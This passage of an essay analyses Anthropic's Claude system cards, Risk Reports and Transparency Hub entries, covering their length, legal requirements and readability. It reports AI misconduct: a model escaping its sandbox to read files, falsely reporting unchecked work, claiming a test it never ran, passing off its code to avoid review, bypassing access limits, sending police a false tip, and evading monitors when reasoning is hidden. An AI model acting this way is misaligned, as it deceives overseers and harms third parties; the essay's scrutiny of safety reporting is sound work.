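That card does have a short subsection, missing from the earlier ones, on an incident during external testing. One of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and said it was reporting it for transparency. A new page nearby covers possible blind spots in the automated behavioural audit.

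Anthropic has also added worked examples of failure. The Fable 5 card has six pages on five cases in which the model fell short of a human researcher. In one, it reported that a software release was healthy without checking properly. In another, it tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review. It also claimed to have found a security problem through a test it had never run. The next three pages cover ordinary uses of the model inside the company, so examples take up about nine of the 17 pages on AI research.

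The Opus 4.6 card helps explain why Anthropic turned to examples. Anthropic could easily rule out the next level of risk from automated research when a model scored below certain benchmark thresholds, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. Anthropic relied instead on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully automate an entry-level remote research or engineering job. Anthropic warned that future evaluations might have to depend more on expert judgement.

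A description of a failure gives readers more to judge than a survey result does, because they can see what the model got wrong and decide whether a competent person would have made the same mistake. But Anthropic chose the cases, and five failures don't show how often the model fails. The equivalent subsection in the Fable 5.1 card is about one page long, so readers have less of this evidence for a stronger model.

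Anthropic has also started to include Claude's review of the alignment assessment, which takes two pages in the Fable 5 card and about one in the cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. A model can read a long draft quickly and may notice an inconsistency that the staff missed. But the review is a weak check on Anthropic's conclusions because Anthropic trained Claude. The Fable 5 card even has a one-page evaluation of Claude's "self-preference", its tendency to favour itself.

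Some new material has not lasted. The Mythos Preview card introduced a largely qualitative section on users' experiences with the model, but the Fable 5 card, published two months later, has no corresponding main section.

### Text repeated from card to card

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called the cards for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 "very similar documents". Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* skipped the introduction to the Opus 5 card because it was, "as usual", unchanged.

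The standard paragraphs on the web crawler and crowd workers are much older than the two Fable cards. Anthropic promised in the Claude 3 card that its web crawler would not enter password-protected pages, and has repeated the promise in similar words ever since. The main change to the paragraph on crowd workers since Claude 4 is that Anthropic now refers to wellness standards in its "procurement contracts" instead of its "Inbound Services Agreement". Removing these paragraphs would shorten a card by less than a page.

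Readers who skip the standard text can miss substantive changes, though, because Anthropic sometimes makes them there. The clearest example is the paragraph on training data. The Claude 3 card states that Anthropic did not train the models on anything users or customers submitted. The Claude 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cards list data from users who had opted in. The Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 cards don't mention users in the list of sources. On the Transparency Hub, Anthropic includes "user data" among the sources for Opus 5.5. It's unclear from the cards whether Anthropic changed its practice each time or only the wording, which matters to customers worried about privacy.

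The Opus 5 introduction also differs from the one for Fable 5, published six weeks earlier. Anthropic added a paragraph on its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets its obligations under California's AI transparency law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Fable 5 introduction had a subsection on new safeguards that the Opus 5 card does not include.

Software that compares two documents could find such changes, but it would also flag many that don't matter. The Opus 5 card opens its RSP section by noting that risks change "as model capabilities advance and deployment contexts expand". The Fable 5.1 card says they change as models "become more capable and are deployed in more and different contexts". The meaning is the same, but a comparison tool would mark the whole sentence as new.

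Repetition lets a reader understand one card without opening the others. In its section on harmful requests, the Sonnet 4.5 card refers readers to section 2.1 of the Claude 4 card for sample prompts instead of repeating them. This makes the Sonnet 4.5 card shorter, but readers have to find the older card to see what kind of request the model refused 99% of the time.

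## What must a card contain, and what is left to separate reports?

The law requires only a small part of what a Claude system card contains. California requires summaries of a developer's risk assessments, and under the European Union's code of practice developers send most of the detail to a regulator. Anthropic decides what else to include. Since 2025 it has put much of its safety argument into separate reports, so anyone who wants to know why the company thinks a new model is safe enough to release usually needs to read at least two documents.

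### What California requires

California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to The National Law Review, it covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, published by Public.Law, requires a developer to post a "transparency report" on its website before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model.

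Every developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its published safety framework. A developer can meet these requirements by including all this information in a system card.

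The basic details would fit on one page, and the summaries can be short. The executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment in about 200 words, including a sentence on outside testing. A cautious lawyer would probably want more, but a few pages might be enough. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill a "very light-touch approach".

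Other parts of the law affect a card's wording more than its length. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full text for five years. Large developers must also assess the risks of using their models internally and send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. They need not publish the summaries.

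### What the EU code requires

The EU's Code of Practice is much more detailed. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can choose to follow it as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on catastrophic and other large-scale risks, which the code calls "systemic". A developer that signs the code agrees to give the European AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model, or within 15 working days of the release if it sends an interim version first.

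In the Model Report, the developer must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that justification. It must include every test result that matters for those risks and explain how it ran and scored the tests. It must also describe its protections, their limitations and its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

For each relevant test, the developer must include at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model received and produced. The random choice matters because a company that picks its own examples can leave out the awkward ones. A record of a model working on its own for hours may be very long, so these examples could easily make a full Model Report longer than a system card.

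The public gets much less than the AI Office, which receives the Model Report without redactions unless national security law requires them. A developer must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and protections, and the developer can leave out sensitive commercial information. The developer doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that meets the code's test for being about as safe as an earlier one, or safer.

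A developer can submit its Model Report through a public link, so Anthropic could use a card as part of its report. The cards already have some of the features the code requires. For example, the code requires a changelog with dates, reasons and version numbers for any update, and the Opus 4.6 changelog has dates and some reasons but no version numbers. It is unclear how much of a card Anthropic also submits to the AI Office.

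### What New York and Anthropic's own policy add

New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk lists the act's main duties as filing disclosures, publishing detailed documents on risk management and reporting safety incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a transparency report with the same deadline and computing threshold as California's.

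Anthropic will therefore probably not have to add much to its cards at first, but New York could later require more detail without passing a new law. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, point out that the final version of the act is closer to California's law but gives a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

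In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to publish more than California requires. Under the current version, it publishes Risk Reports as well as system cards, every three to six months according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). But Anthropic can change its own policy. The table of contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists several changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons, and changes to how Anthropic redacts and reviews Risk Reports.

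### How much of the length the rules explain

The RSP evaluations and cyber tests fill 45 of the Fable 5.1 card's 212 pages, or about a fifth. Misalignment is also a catastrophic risk, and adding the alignment assessment brings the total to 94 pages, or 44%. That is a generous upper limit on how much of the card California's law requires, because the law asks only for summaries of this material. It requires nothing on capability benchmarks or model welfare, which fill another 67 pages.

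The timing also suggests that the laws were not the main cause of the growth. The Claude 4 card was already 123 pages long in May 2025, before the EU published the final code and seven months before California's law took effect. The rules may now stop Anthropic from dropping some sections altogether, but it could meet California's requirements with a much shorter document.

### The separate reports since 2025

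Anthropic has published at least seven documents that contain safety material a reader might otherwise expect in a card.

| Document | Published | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Report on activating ASL-3 protections | May 2025 | Protections for Opus 4 |
| Pilot risk report | 2025 | Risk as of early summer 2025 |
| Sabotage Risk Report | 10 February 2026 | Harmful autonomous actions by Opus 4.6 |
| Risk Report | February 2026 | Risk across Anthropic's models |
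| Alignment Risk Update | by May 2026 | Misalignment risk from Mythos Preview |
| Risk Report | 14 August 2026 | Risk across Anthropic's models, including an unreleased one |
| Report on unintended actions | 9 October 2026 | Incidents on other organisations' systems |

Under earlier versions of the RSP, Anthropic wrote a Capability Report on what a model could do and a Safeguards Report on whether its protections were good enough. These were mainly internal documents. The Opus 4.6 card describes how Anthropic used the Capability Report. Specialist teams tested the model and summarised their findings, and a separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised the summary. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then read both and decided which safety level applied.

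The public could read the decision and the test results in the card. But Anthropic's description of the process doesn't link to the Capability Report or mention what the internal critics objected to. That omission matters most in close cases, and Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out the next thresholds.

Anthropic published its report on activating ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it first applied them, and still referred readers to the report nine months later in the Opus 4.6 card. Filters and security controls often stay in place from one model to the next, so it makes sense to describe them once. But readers can't tell from an old report what Anthropic has changed since.

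Anthropic tried out a fuller kind of risk assessment in a 2025 pilot report. It removed some passages from the public version because they could help people misuse AI or were commercially sensitive. Anthropic (2025) gave the complete text to its internal stress-testing team and to METR, the outside testing organisation, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

### The Opus 4.6 report that came five days late

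The Sabotage Risk Report came about because it was difficult to show that a model was still below the RSP's next threshold for automated AI research. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic promised that for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, it would write the kind of sabotage report that the threshold would require. That way, its compliance with the policy wouldn't depend on judging whether the model had crossed the threshold.

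Opus 4.6 was the first test of that promise. The card released with the model on 5 February 2026 said the report would follow "shortly after the launch". Anthropic published the report on 10 February, added links to it in the card the same day, and revised the card again on 17 February. Copies saved at launch have no changelog and no links to the report, only the statement that it would follow.

For five days, readers had Anthropic's conclusion and its survey of 16 employees, but not the full argument that was supposed to make that kind of evidence less important. Many people write about a new model during that period. Mowshowitz published his review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, before the links appeared, and noted that Anthropic had put no ASL-4 protections in place "other than promising to give us a sabotage report".

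The missing report's contents list reaches page 52 and includes sections on how Anthropic monitors its coding tool, Claude Code, and protects the model's weights. Anthropic argues in the report that the risk of Opus 4.6 taking autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe is "very low but not negligible". The report leaves out cases in which people deliberately cause the harm.

The model was already in public use when outsiders first saw the full argument, so they could not have objected to it before the launch. The delay was only five days, though, and the card included a short assessment of sabotage risk. California's law requires only summaries at release.

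### The Risk Reports of 2026

Later the same month, Anthropic moved from a report on one model to reports on its models as a group. The first main section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) is again about sabotage. It begins with what Anthropic would expect from experience with earlier models and training methods, then turns to the results of its alignment tests. The corresponding section in the August report, "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", makes a more elaborate argument.

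The August report has 186 pages and includes information that wouldn't fit naturally in any card. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic used it to reveal "Model 2", a model more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic had not released Model 2, so it had no card. The report also disclosed that Anthropic had handled 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its biological weapons filters, which The Next Web covers in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Because this was a failure in how the company operated, a document about a single new model could easily have left it out.

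In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of these reports at first. He thought Anthropic was disclosing a lot that it didn't have to, and that some of it was alarming. He also noted that he now had another 186 pages to read every so often, almost all of them new material. If each page has as much text as a page of a recent card, they would take about four hours to read.

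Even a report every few months leaves gaps. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a standalone report on unintended actions by its models. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* describes how the models exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they shouldn't have and bypassed restrictions on access to public data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. In one automated test, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

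Anthropic said the incidents had "minimal real-world impact". Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting their incident unacceptable. Anthropic had published the model's card nine months before the tip, so the card couldn't have covered it. The August Risk Report couldn't have covered the incidents either, because Anthropic discovered them in late September. A standalone report was the fastest way to disclose them, but someone who looks for information about Haiku 4.5 in its card might never find that report.

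The EU code partly addresses this problem. A developer must update its Model Report if an incident or near miss seriously undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable. But this rule applies to the report for the AI Office, and the duty to publish a summary of the update has the same exceptions as before.

### Cards as updates

The Risk Report now contains the general argument, so Anthropic can use a card to explain what a new model changes, often by comparing the model with a stronger or more recent one. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond its most capable model, and it wrote no new Risk Report for the release. It reached a similar conclusion about Sonnet 5. For Opus 5, Anthropic noted that it had already judged Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying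 tendencies.

This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating an analysis, because if a model is less capable than one Anthropic has already assessed, and behaves no worse, most of the earlier conclusions should still apply. But the reader has to know what those conclusions were based on. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic says the model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered "disqualifying for CB-2" in Mythos 5.1. Someone who has read only the summary may need a different card to find out what those weaknesses were.

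Small changes can also add up over a series of comparisons. *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes Anthropic's assessment that Opus 4.8's alignment risk was very low but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Anthropic referred readers to the Alignment Risk Update and the Opus 4.7 card for that assessment. A month later, it described Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. The label "very low" stayed the same while Anthropic thought the risk was rising. Mowshowitz, who wrote *Claude Opus 4.8*, expected the rise to continue because models were becoming more capable faster than alignment methods were improving.

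A comparison can also go out of date. The Opus 5 card came out on 24 July and referred to Fable 5's "very low" risk. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its assessment of misalignment risk to "low" in the August Risk Report, so the July version of the card gives an outdated level.

### Following one claim from card to report

The Opus 5.5 release shows how much work it takes to check a single conclusion. Most people would start with the launch post of 22 September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Its opening paragraph on safety says that the model had the best scores so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit and was much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. It gives no overall level of risk and refers readers to the system card for details.

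In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic writes in one sentence that its assessment "remains" that misalignment poses a low risk of catastrophe, and it refers readers to the August Risk Report for the argument. Anthropic had raised the level less than six weeks earlier, but a new reader could take "remains" to mean that it had been the same for a long time. Anthropic explained the change in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, where it wrote that incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Someone who goes directly from the Opus 5.5 summary to the Risk Report will skip that card.

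In the August report, the misalignment section begins on page 17 and the overall assessment is on page 71. The pages between set out an argument with eight main claims. Anthropic first argues that its models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", which would let them do harm without anyone noticing. It then considers misalignment it already knows about and misalignment it may have missed. The unknown kind could be "pervasive", affecting the model's behaviour generally, or "context-dependent", appearing only in certain situations.

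Anthropic expects little harm from known misalignment or severe context-dependent misalignment, and thinks its protections would probably prevent a catastrophe from either. But it considers its protections against unknown pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. The low risk rating therefore depends heavily on another of the eight claims, that severe misalignment of this kind is "very unlikely" to exist.

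Anthropic supports that claim with four lines of evidence:

- its experience with earlier models
- its experiments with training processes that it deliberately designed to be adversarial
- the particular training that the current models received
- the results of its alignment assessment

Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent, but they may share a weakness. For instance, if models often behave better when they recognise a test, both the current assessment and Anthropic's experience with earlier models could be too reassuring. Anthropic lists as one of the section's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The card's summary omits this part of the argument.

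The report also can't settle the question for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released more than five weeks after publishing the report. The main argument is about Mythos 5 and Model 2, and a section of about a page covers other models. To find out whether the eight claims still hold for Opus 5.5, a reader has to compare the alignment results in the card with the report's argument.

Outside review came later still. METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October, four weeks after the release of Opus 5.5, so someone deciding in September whether to trust the "low" rating could not have read it. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but the reviewers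 say that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication check.

### Less repetition, but no complete argument

Separate reports avoid a lot of repetition. The misalignment section of the August report takes up at least 67 pages, including an appendix on how Anthropic monitors its own use of the models. Anthropic published at least four cards between mid-August and 9 November. Reprinting the section in each would have added about 270 pages, and regular readers would have had to check each copy for changes.

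A separate schedule also gives Anthropic more time. Anthropic has to finish a card by the model's launch, and the Opus 4.6 card has a subsection on "evaluation integrity under time pressure". A Risk Report isn't tied to one release, so Anthropic can delay it if a problem needs more investigation. The report can also cover risks that don't belong to one model, such as those from Anthropic's internal use of AI.

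Someone who wants the full case for a recent model may not have less to read, though. The Fable 5.1 card is 105 pages shorter than the Fable 5 card, but together with the August report it comes to 398 pages, 81 more than the Fable 5 card alone. The comparison is not quite fair, because readers of the Fable 5 card also had the February Risk Report to consult.

The larger problem is that no single document contains that case. The Risk Report has the general argument and the card has the evidence about the new model, so readers have to work out how the two fit together. They also have to check the dates, because either document may predate an important incident or a change in Anthropic's assessment.

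A reference to another document works well for protections that rarely change. It works less well for a judgement such as "low", because the reader needs to know which parts of the argument the new model affects. Anthropic could show this without reprinting the report by adding a one-page table to each card. The table would list the eight claims, the page where each one starts in the Risk Report, and whether the new model's results strengthen or weaken it.

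## How easy is a card to read, and what do its summaries leave out?

Claude system cards are fairly easy to search but hard to read. By a standard readability formula, readers need about sixteen years of schooling to understand the part of the Opus 5.5 card's summary that covers the most serious risks. The matching text on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which is meant to be the accessible version, requires about the same. The summaries are mostly accurate, but someone who reads only a summary can miss unfavourable results. One summary also gave the wrong level of risk for sixteen days in June 2026.

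### Finding a passage

A PDF looks the same to everyone with the same revision, which helps people quote a page or discuss a chart. It works less well on a phone, where readers have to zoom in and drag each page around. Few people will spend a working day reading the Fable 5 card from start to finish, so most need a way to find the part they want.

The card's table of contents lists about 250 numbered headings over seven pages. They go up to five levels deep, and ten of the twelve at the deepest level are in the alignment assessment. For example, the results on whether the model misleads users are in section 6.2.3.1.3. To find them in the table of contents, a reader has to guess that they are under "Primary behavioral evidence", then "Automated behavioral audit", then "Primary results". Searching the PDF for "misleading" is probably quicker.

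Searching works only if the reader knows what to type. Some headings give the finding, such as "Grader awareness increases during training" or "Claude says it tested work end to end, when it had not". Many others are just the names of tests, including MASK, DRACO, CritPt and HLE, so someone who wants to know whether Claude will lie under pressure has no reason to search for "MASK".

Section numbers are still useful for citing a passage because they are more stable than page numbers. Between the revisions of 11 June and 25 June, the results for CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, moved from page 286 to page 287 but stayed in section 8.16.8. The safest reference gives both the section number and the revision date.

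The cards themselves used to be harder to find. When Simon Willison wrote about the Claude 4 card in May 2025, he linked directly to the PDF because, as far as he could tell, it had no landing page. Readers can now follow the link in each model's entry on the Transparency Hub or use the list in Anthropic's developer documentation. Both are organised by model, so it is easier to find the card for Opus 5.5 than every card with a result on election misinformation.

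The Fable 5 card, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, also has an unofficial web edition. It puts the text on a single page that adjusts to the screen size and is easier to copy from or give to an AI model to summarise. A GitHub account called "malob" hosts it, but it is unclear who runs the account or why they made the page. The edition keeps the section numbers but has no page numbers, and its changelog stops at 11 June, so it lacks the later corrections. Anyone quoting from it should check the wording against Anthropic's latest PDF.

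### How difficult the prose is

The Flesch-Kincaid grade formula estimates how many years of American schooling someone needs to follow a text. It dates from the 1970s, when researchers developed it for the US Navy, and it considers only the length of the sentences and the length of the words:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A score of 8 suits a typical thirteen- or fourteen-year-old, and 16 corresponds to the last year of an American bachelor's degree.

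The table applies the formula to two texts about Opus 5.5. One is the RSP part of the card's executive summary, where Anthropic gives its conclusions on weapons, automated AI research and misalignment in three short paragraphs. The other is the RSP part of the model's entry on the Hub, which covers the same conclusions. The hand count leaves out headings and treats a hyphenated term as one word. Syllables in numbers and abbreviations are counted as read aloud, so "5.5" has three.

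| | Executive summary | Transparency Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 8 | 18 |
| Words | 196 | 462 |
| Syllables | 376 | 861 |
| Words per sentence | 24.5 | 25.7 |
| Syllables per word | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 16.6 | 16.4 |

The executive summary's score is 0.39 × 24.5 + 11.8 × 1.918 − 15.59 = 16.6. The difference between this and the Hub's score is too small to matter. Counting each number and abbreviation as one syllable lowers both scores to about 15 and makes the Hub's slightly higher instead.

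So on this measure, the Hub's text is no easier to read than the card's. It is also more than twice as long and has the longest sentence in either text, at 51 words. In that sentence, Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as "broadly as capable as previous models we have conservatively treated as able" to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. A reader has to work out that Anthropic isn't sure the earlier models could do this, assumed that they could, and is making the same assumption about Opus 5.5.

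The formula misses a lot, though, and the Hub is still the better place for a newcomer to start. The Hub explains alignment risk as the risk that a model behaves in ways Anthropic did not intend, while the card's executive summary uses "alignment risks" and "misalignment" without defining either. The summary also mentions that Anthropic has found no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak". A jailbreak is a way of getting a model past its safeguards, but the formula rates the word as easy as "football" because both have two syllables.

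Defining a term can make a score worse. In the Hub's entry for Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic writes that the model almost never completed a secret task when a monitor could read its "reasoning", which it defines in brackets as the step-by-step thinking the model writes out before it acts. Removing that definition improves the sentence's score from 13.4 to 12.2, although most people would find the shorter sentence harder to understand.

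The formula also doesn't measure vagueness. The most important word in both Opus 5.5 texts is "low", Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment. The word scores as easy because it has one syllable, but Anthropic doesn't explain in either text how likely a catastrophe would have to be for the risk to count as medium. Shuffling the words within each sentence wouldn't change the score either. A better test would be to ask people outside the field to read both texts and explain what Anthropic concluded and why.

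### From abstract to executive summary

The summaries at the front of the cards have become more informative. The November 2025 card for Opus 4.5 opens with an abstract that is mostly a list of what the card covers. Readers can learn from it that Anthropic ran a certain kind of test, but often not what the test found.

Anthropic used the heading "Abstract" again for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the Mythos Preview card had an abstract in April. Anthropic then switched to "Executive summary", either with the Opus 4.7 card or with the Opus 4.8 card that followed on 28 May. The Opus 4.8 summary still begins by introducing a list of sections, but the first entry also gives a conclusion, that the model does not advance the capability frontier.

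Most of the summary in the Fable 5 card, published twelve days later, consists of findings, many of them unflattering. Anthropic reports that its judgement on novel weapons was much less clear than for earlier models, and that the model's responses on suicide and self-harm had got worse in some ways. It also says the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that analysis of the model's internal activity indicates it is aware that these actions are transgressive.

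The Fable 5 summary contains no test scores. It describes the underlying model as "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8 in its behaviour and "slightly behind" Mythos Preview, but readers can't tell how large the differences are or whether they might be due to chance. The summary also has no section numbers, so readers who want to check a claim have to go back to the seven-page contents list.

A two-page summary has to leave some of this out. The Fable 5.1 card is a third shorter but has a four-page summary, so Anthropic may have decided that two pages were too few. Extra pages are most useful if they contain the scores behind the main comparisons.

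### One bad result at every level of detail

Someone who wants to know how safe a new Claude model is can now stop at any of five levels of detail:

- the launch post
- the model's entry on the Transparency Hub
- the card's executive summary
- the findings at the start of a section
- the full results

Only some sections of a card have the fourth level. In the Fable 5 card, the sections on RSP evaluations, alignment, model welfare and capabilities each have a heading for a summary of findings. The cyber section has a short introduction on capabilities and protections. The contents list has no similar entry for safeguards or agentic safety, so a reader goes from one paragraph at the front of the card to the individual tests.

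This matters for one of the less favourable results for Opus 5.5, how often it refuses malicious requests when it works as a coding agent. A customer would probably begin with the launch post, but that result isn't in the post's opening summary of safety. There, Anthropic mentions the model's record audit scores and its better resistance than Opus 5 to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic also says that it has broadened its alignment testing, but that the testing "still has limits".

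It isn't in the model's own Hub entry either. That entry covers disordered eating, attempts to escape from a sandbox and the RSP evaluations.

The result first appears in the card's executive summary, where Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of the models it evaluated, "but also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate". The admission is clear, and putting both halves in one sentence helps readers see the trade-off. But the summary gives no figure, so readers can't tell whether the model's refusal rate was lower than the others' by a fraction of a point or by a wide margin.

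The Fable 5 card is the best guide to what a reader will find at the fourth level. Its agentic safety section starts directly with the tests on page 87, the first of which is section 5.1.1, on malicious use of Claude Code. The Haiku 5.5 card also puts its test of harmful coding requests in section 5.1.1, so that section is the place to look for the full results in the Opus 5.5 card.

The figure is quicker to find in the Hub's entry for a different model, Haiku 5.5, though few people would think to look there. In that entry, Anthropic compares the refusal rates of several Claude models. It gave each model 61 requests that break its rules, such as requests to write malware, and ran each request ten times. Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of the time, compared with 84.3% for Haiku 5.5, 85.2% for Sonnet 5.5 and 88.5% for Mythos 5.1, so it failed to refuse about 116 times in 610 attempts.

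The older Haiku 4.5 did much worse, at 66.6%. If this is the same test, "lowest" in the Opus 5.5 summary refers only to the models Anthropic chose for that comparison.

Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards in its products, so a malicious user would probably succeed less often in practice. Opus 5.5's willingness to help also benefits people who defend computer systems, because their requests often look suspicious. But a company that relies on the model itself to refuse harmful requests would want to know that it failed to refuse them about a fifth of the time in this test.

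A second result has a similar problem. Anthropic tests whether a model can carry out a secret task without a monitor catching it. In the Opus 5.5 entry on the Hub, it reports that monitors almost always detected the model when they could read its reasoning, "which is how our monitoring works in practice", but gives no result for when they couldn't. According to the Haiku 5.5 entry, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time on one test when the monitor couldn't see its reasoning, compared with 6% for Haiku 5.5.

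Anthropic has a good reason to emphasise the condition that matches real use. But the higher figure shows how much safety depends on being able to read the model's reasoning, and people who look up Opus 5.5 should be able to find that figure under the model's name.

Launch posts can also be accurate about one test but leave readers with too broad an impression. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that the model matches or improves on Sonnet 5 on most measures of alignment in the behavioural audit. The Hub supports this for honesty, with results from about 4,100 simulated sessions that seem to be part of the same audit. Sonnet 5.5 did better on seven of eight kinds of misleading behaviour and about the same on the eighth. But in other tests, it gave slightly more wrong answers to factual questions than Sonnet 5, although it also gave more right ones, and under pressure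 it was less likely to stick to what it believed.

A less detailed level can still include facts that a more detailed one omits. On the RSP evaluations, the Hub's entry for Opus 5.5 has useful facts that the card's executive summary lacks. The summary describes the model as "far from substituting" for Anthropic's researchers. On the Hub, Anthropic adds that the model scored 55.8% on a test built from real engineering problems, and that it would expect a model that could replace its research staff to reach 85%.

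The Hub also describes the weaknesses that kept Opus 5.5 below the threshold for novel weapons, while the summary only mentions that they exist. The model struggled to come up with new ideas and sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts. It also made errors that users without expertise in the area didn't notice.

Readers could move between these documents more easily if Anthropic attached a section number to every claim, as it has begun to do on the Hub. In the Sonnet 5.5 entry, each honesty result ends with the number of the section that has the details, and the description of MASK includes what the test measures as well as a reference to section 6.3.2.2. The entry for Opus 5.5, released six days earlier, gives a section number only for capabilities.

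### Different topics for different models

The Hub's entries have little in common apart from the RSP evaluations. The table shows the other topics Anthropic covers for four recent models, with one weak result from each entry.

| Model | Main topics besides the RSP | A weak result in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Self-harm, attacks on computer use, honesty | Sometimes implied that self-harm was a valid way to cope |
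| Opus 5.5 | Disordered eating, sandbox escapes | Commented on users' bodies in photographs more readily than Opus 5 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Political even-handedness, honesty | Acknowledged other political views slightly less often than Sonnet 5 through the API |
| Haiku 5.5 | Elections, agentic safety | Remained more vulnerable to prompt injection than Opus 5.5 |

The last column shows that Anthropic also uses the Hub to report bad news. In the Fable 5.1 entry, it says it changed the standing instructions on its own website to reduce the problem with self-harm, but this only partly worked. It also says other developers should add similar protections, which is practical advice for a business building a service that distressed people might use.

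Models are hard to compare using the Hub. A school choosing between Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 might care about both disordered eating and political bias. The Hub gives a detailed account of disordered eating for Opus and of political bias for Sonnet. The Sonnet entry reports a score of 97.9% for even-handedness through the API, up from 86.2% for Sonnet 5, and includes a comparison with other models. But the school would have to know to look there for the Opus score. To find Sonnet's results on disordered eating, it would need to open the Sonnet card.

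Anthropic describes the entries as summaries of "select" or "key" evaluations and refers readers to the cards for the rest, but it doesn't explain in the entries how it chose those evaluations. Sometimes a reason is easy to guess. Election tests are timely for a model released in October 2026, a month before the US midterm elections. Sandbox escapes became more pressing after Claude models acted outside their limits in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic may also prefer subjects on which a model has changed a lot.

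Those are sensible reasons for a news item, but they make the Hub less useful as a reference. Including the same short list of tests in every entry would solve most of the problem, and Anthropic could still add a topic or two for each model. The list could include refusal of harmful coding requests, prompt injection, factual errors and secret tasks with the reasoning hidden, since Anthropic already reports all of these for some models.

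The entries differ even in which basic facts they include. The July entry for Opus 5 gives the model's knowledge cutoff date, the services where customers can use it, and the cloud providers and software used to develop it. The entries for the models Anthropic released in September and October leave these out.

Anthropic also seems to have copied some of the text from a card without adapting it. In the Fable 5.1 entry, a paragraph begins "Across both scenarios" but doesn't explain what the scenarios are, and the models it compares are Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. The Mythos 5.1 entry names one of the universities behind a hacking benchmark as "UC Santa 50 Barbara", where the 50 is probably a page number from the PDF. These slips don't change any result, but the first would confuse newcomers, who are the most likely to use the Hub instead of the card.

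### The wrong risk level in the Fable 5 summary

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the card's executive summary wrongly described the alignment risk as "low". Section 2.4, which contains the assessment, put it at "very low".

Anthropic revised the card two days later, changing British spellings to American ones and correcting several figures in which "Mythos" should have been "Fable", but it left the wrong risk level in the summary. It corrected the risk level on 25 June, sixteen days after publication, and recorded the change in the changelog.

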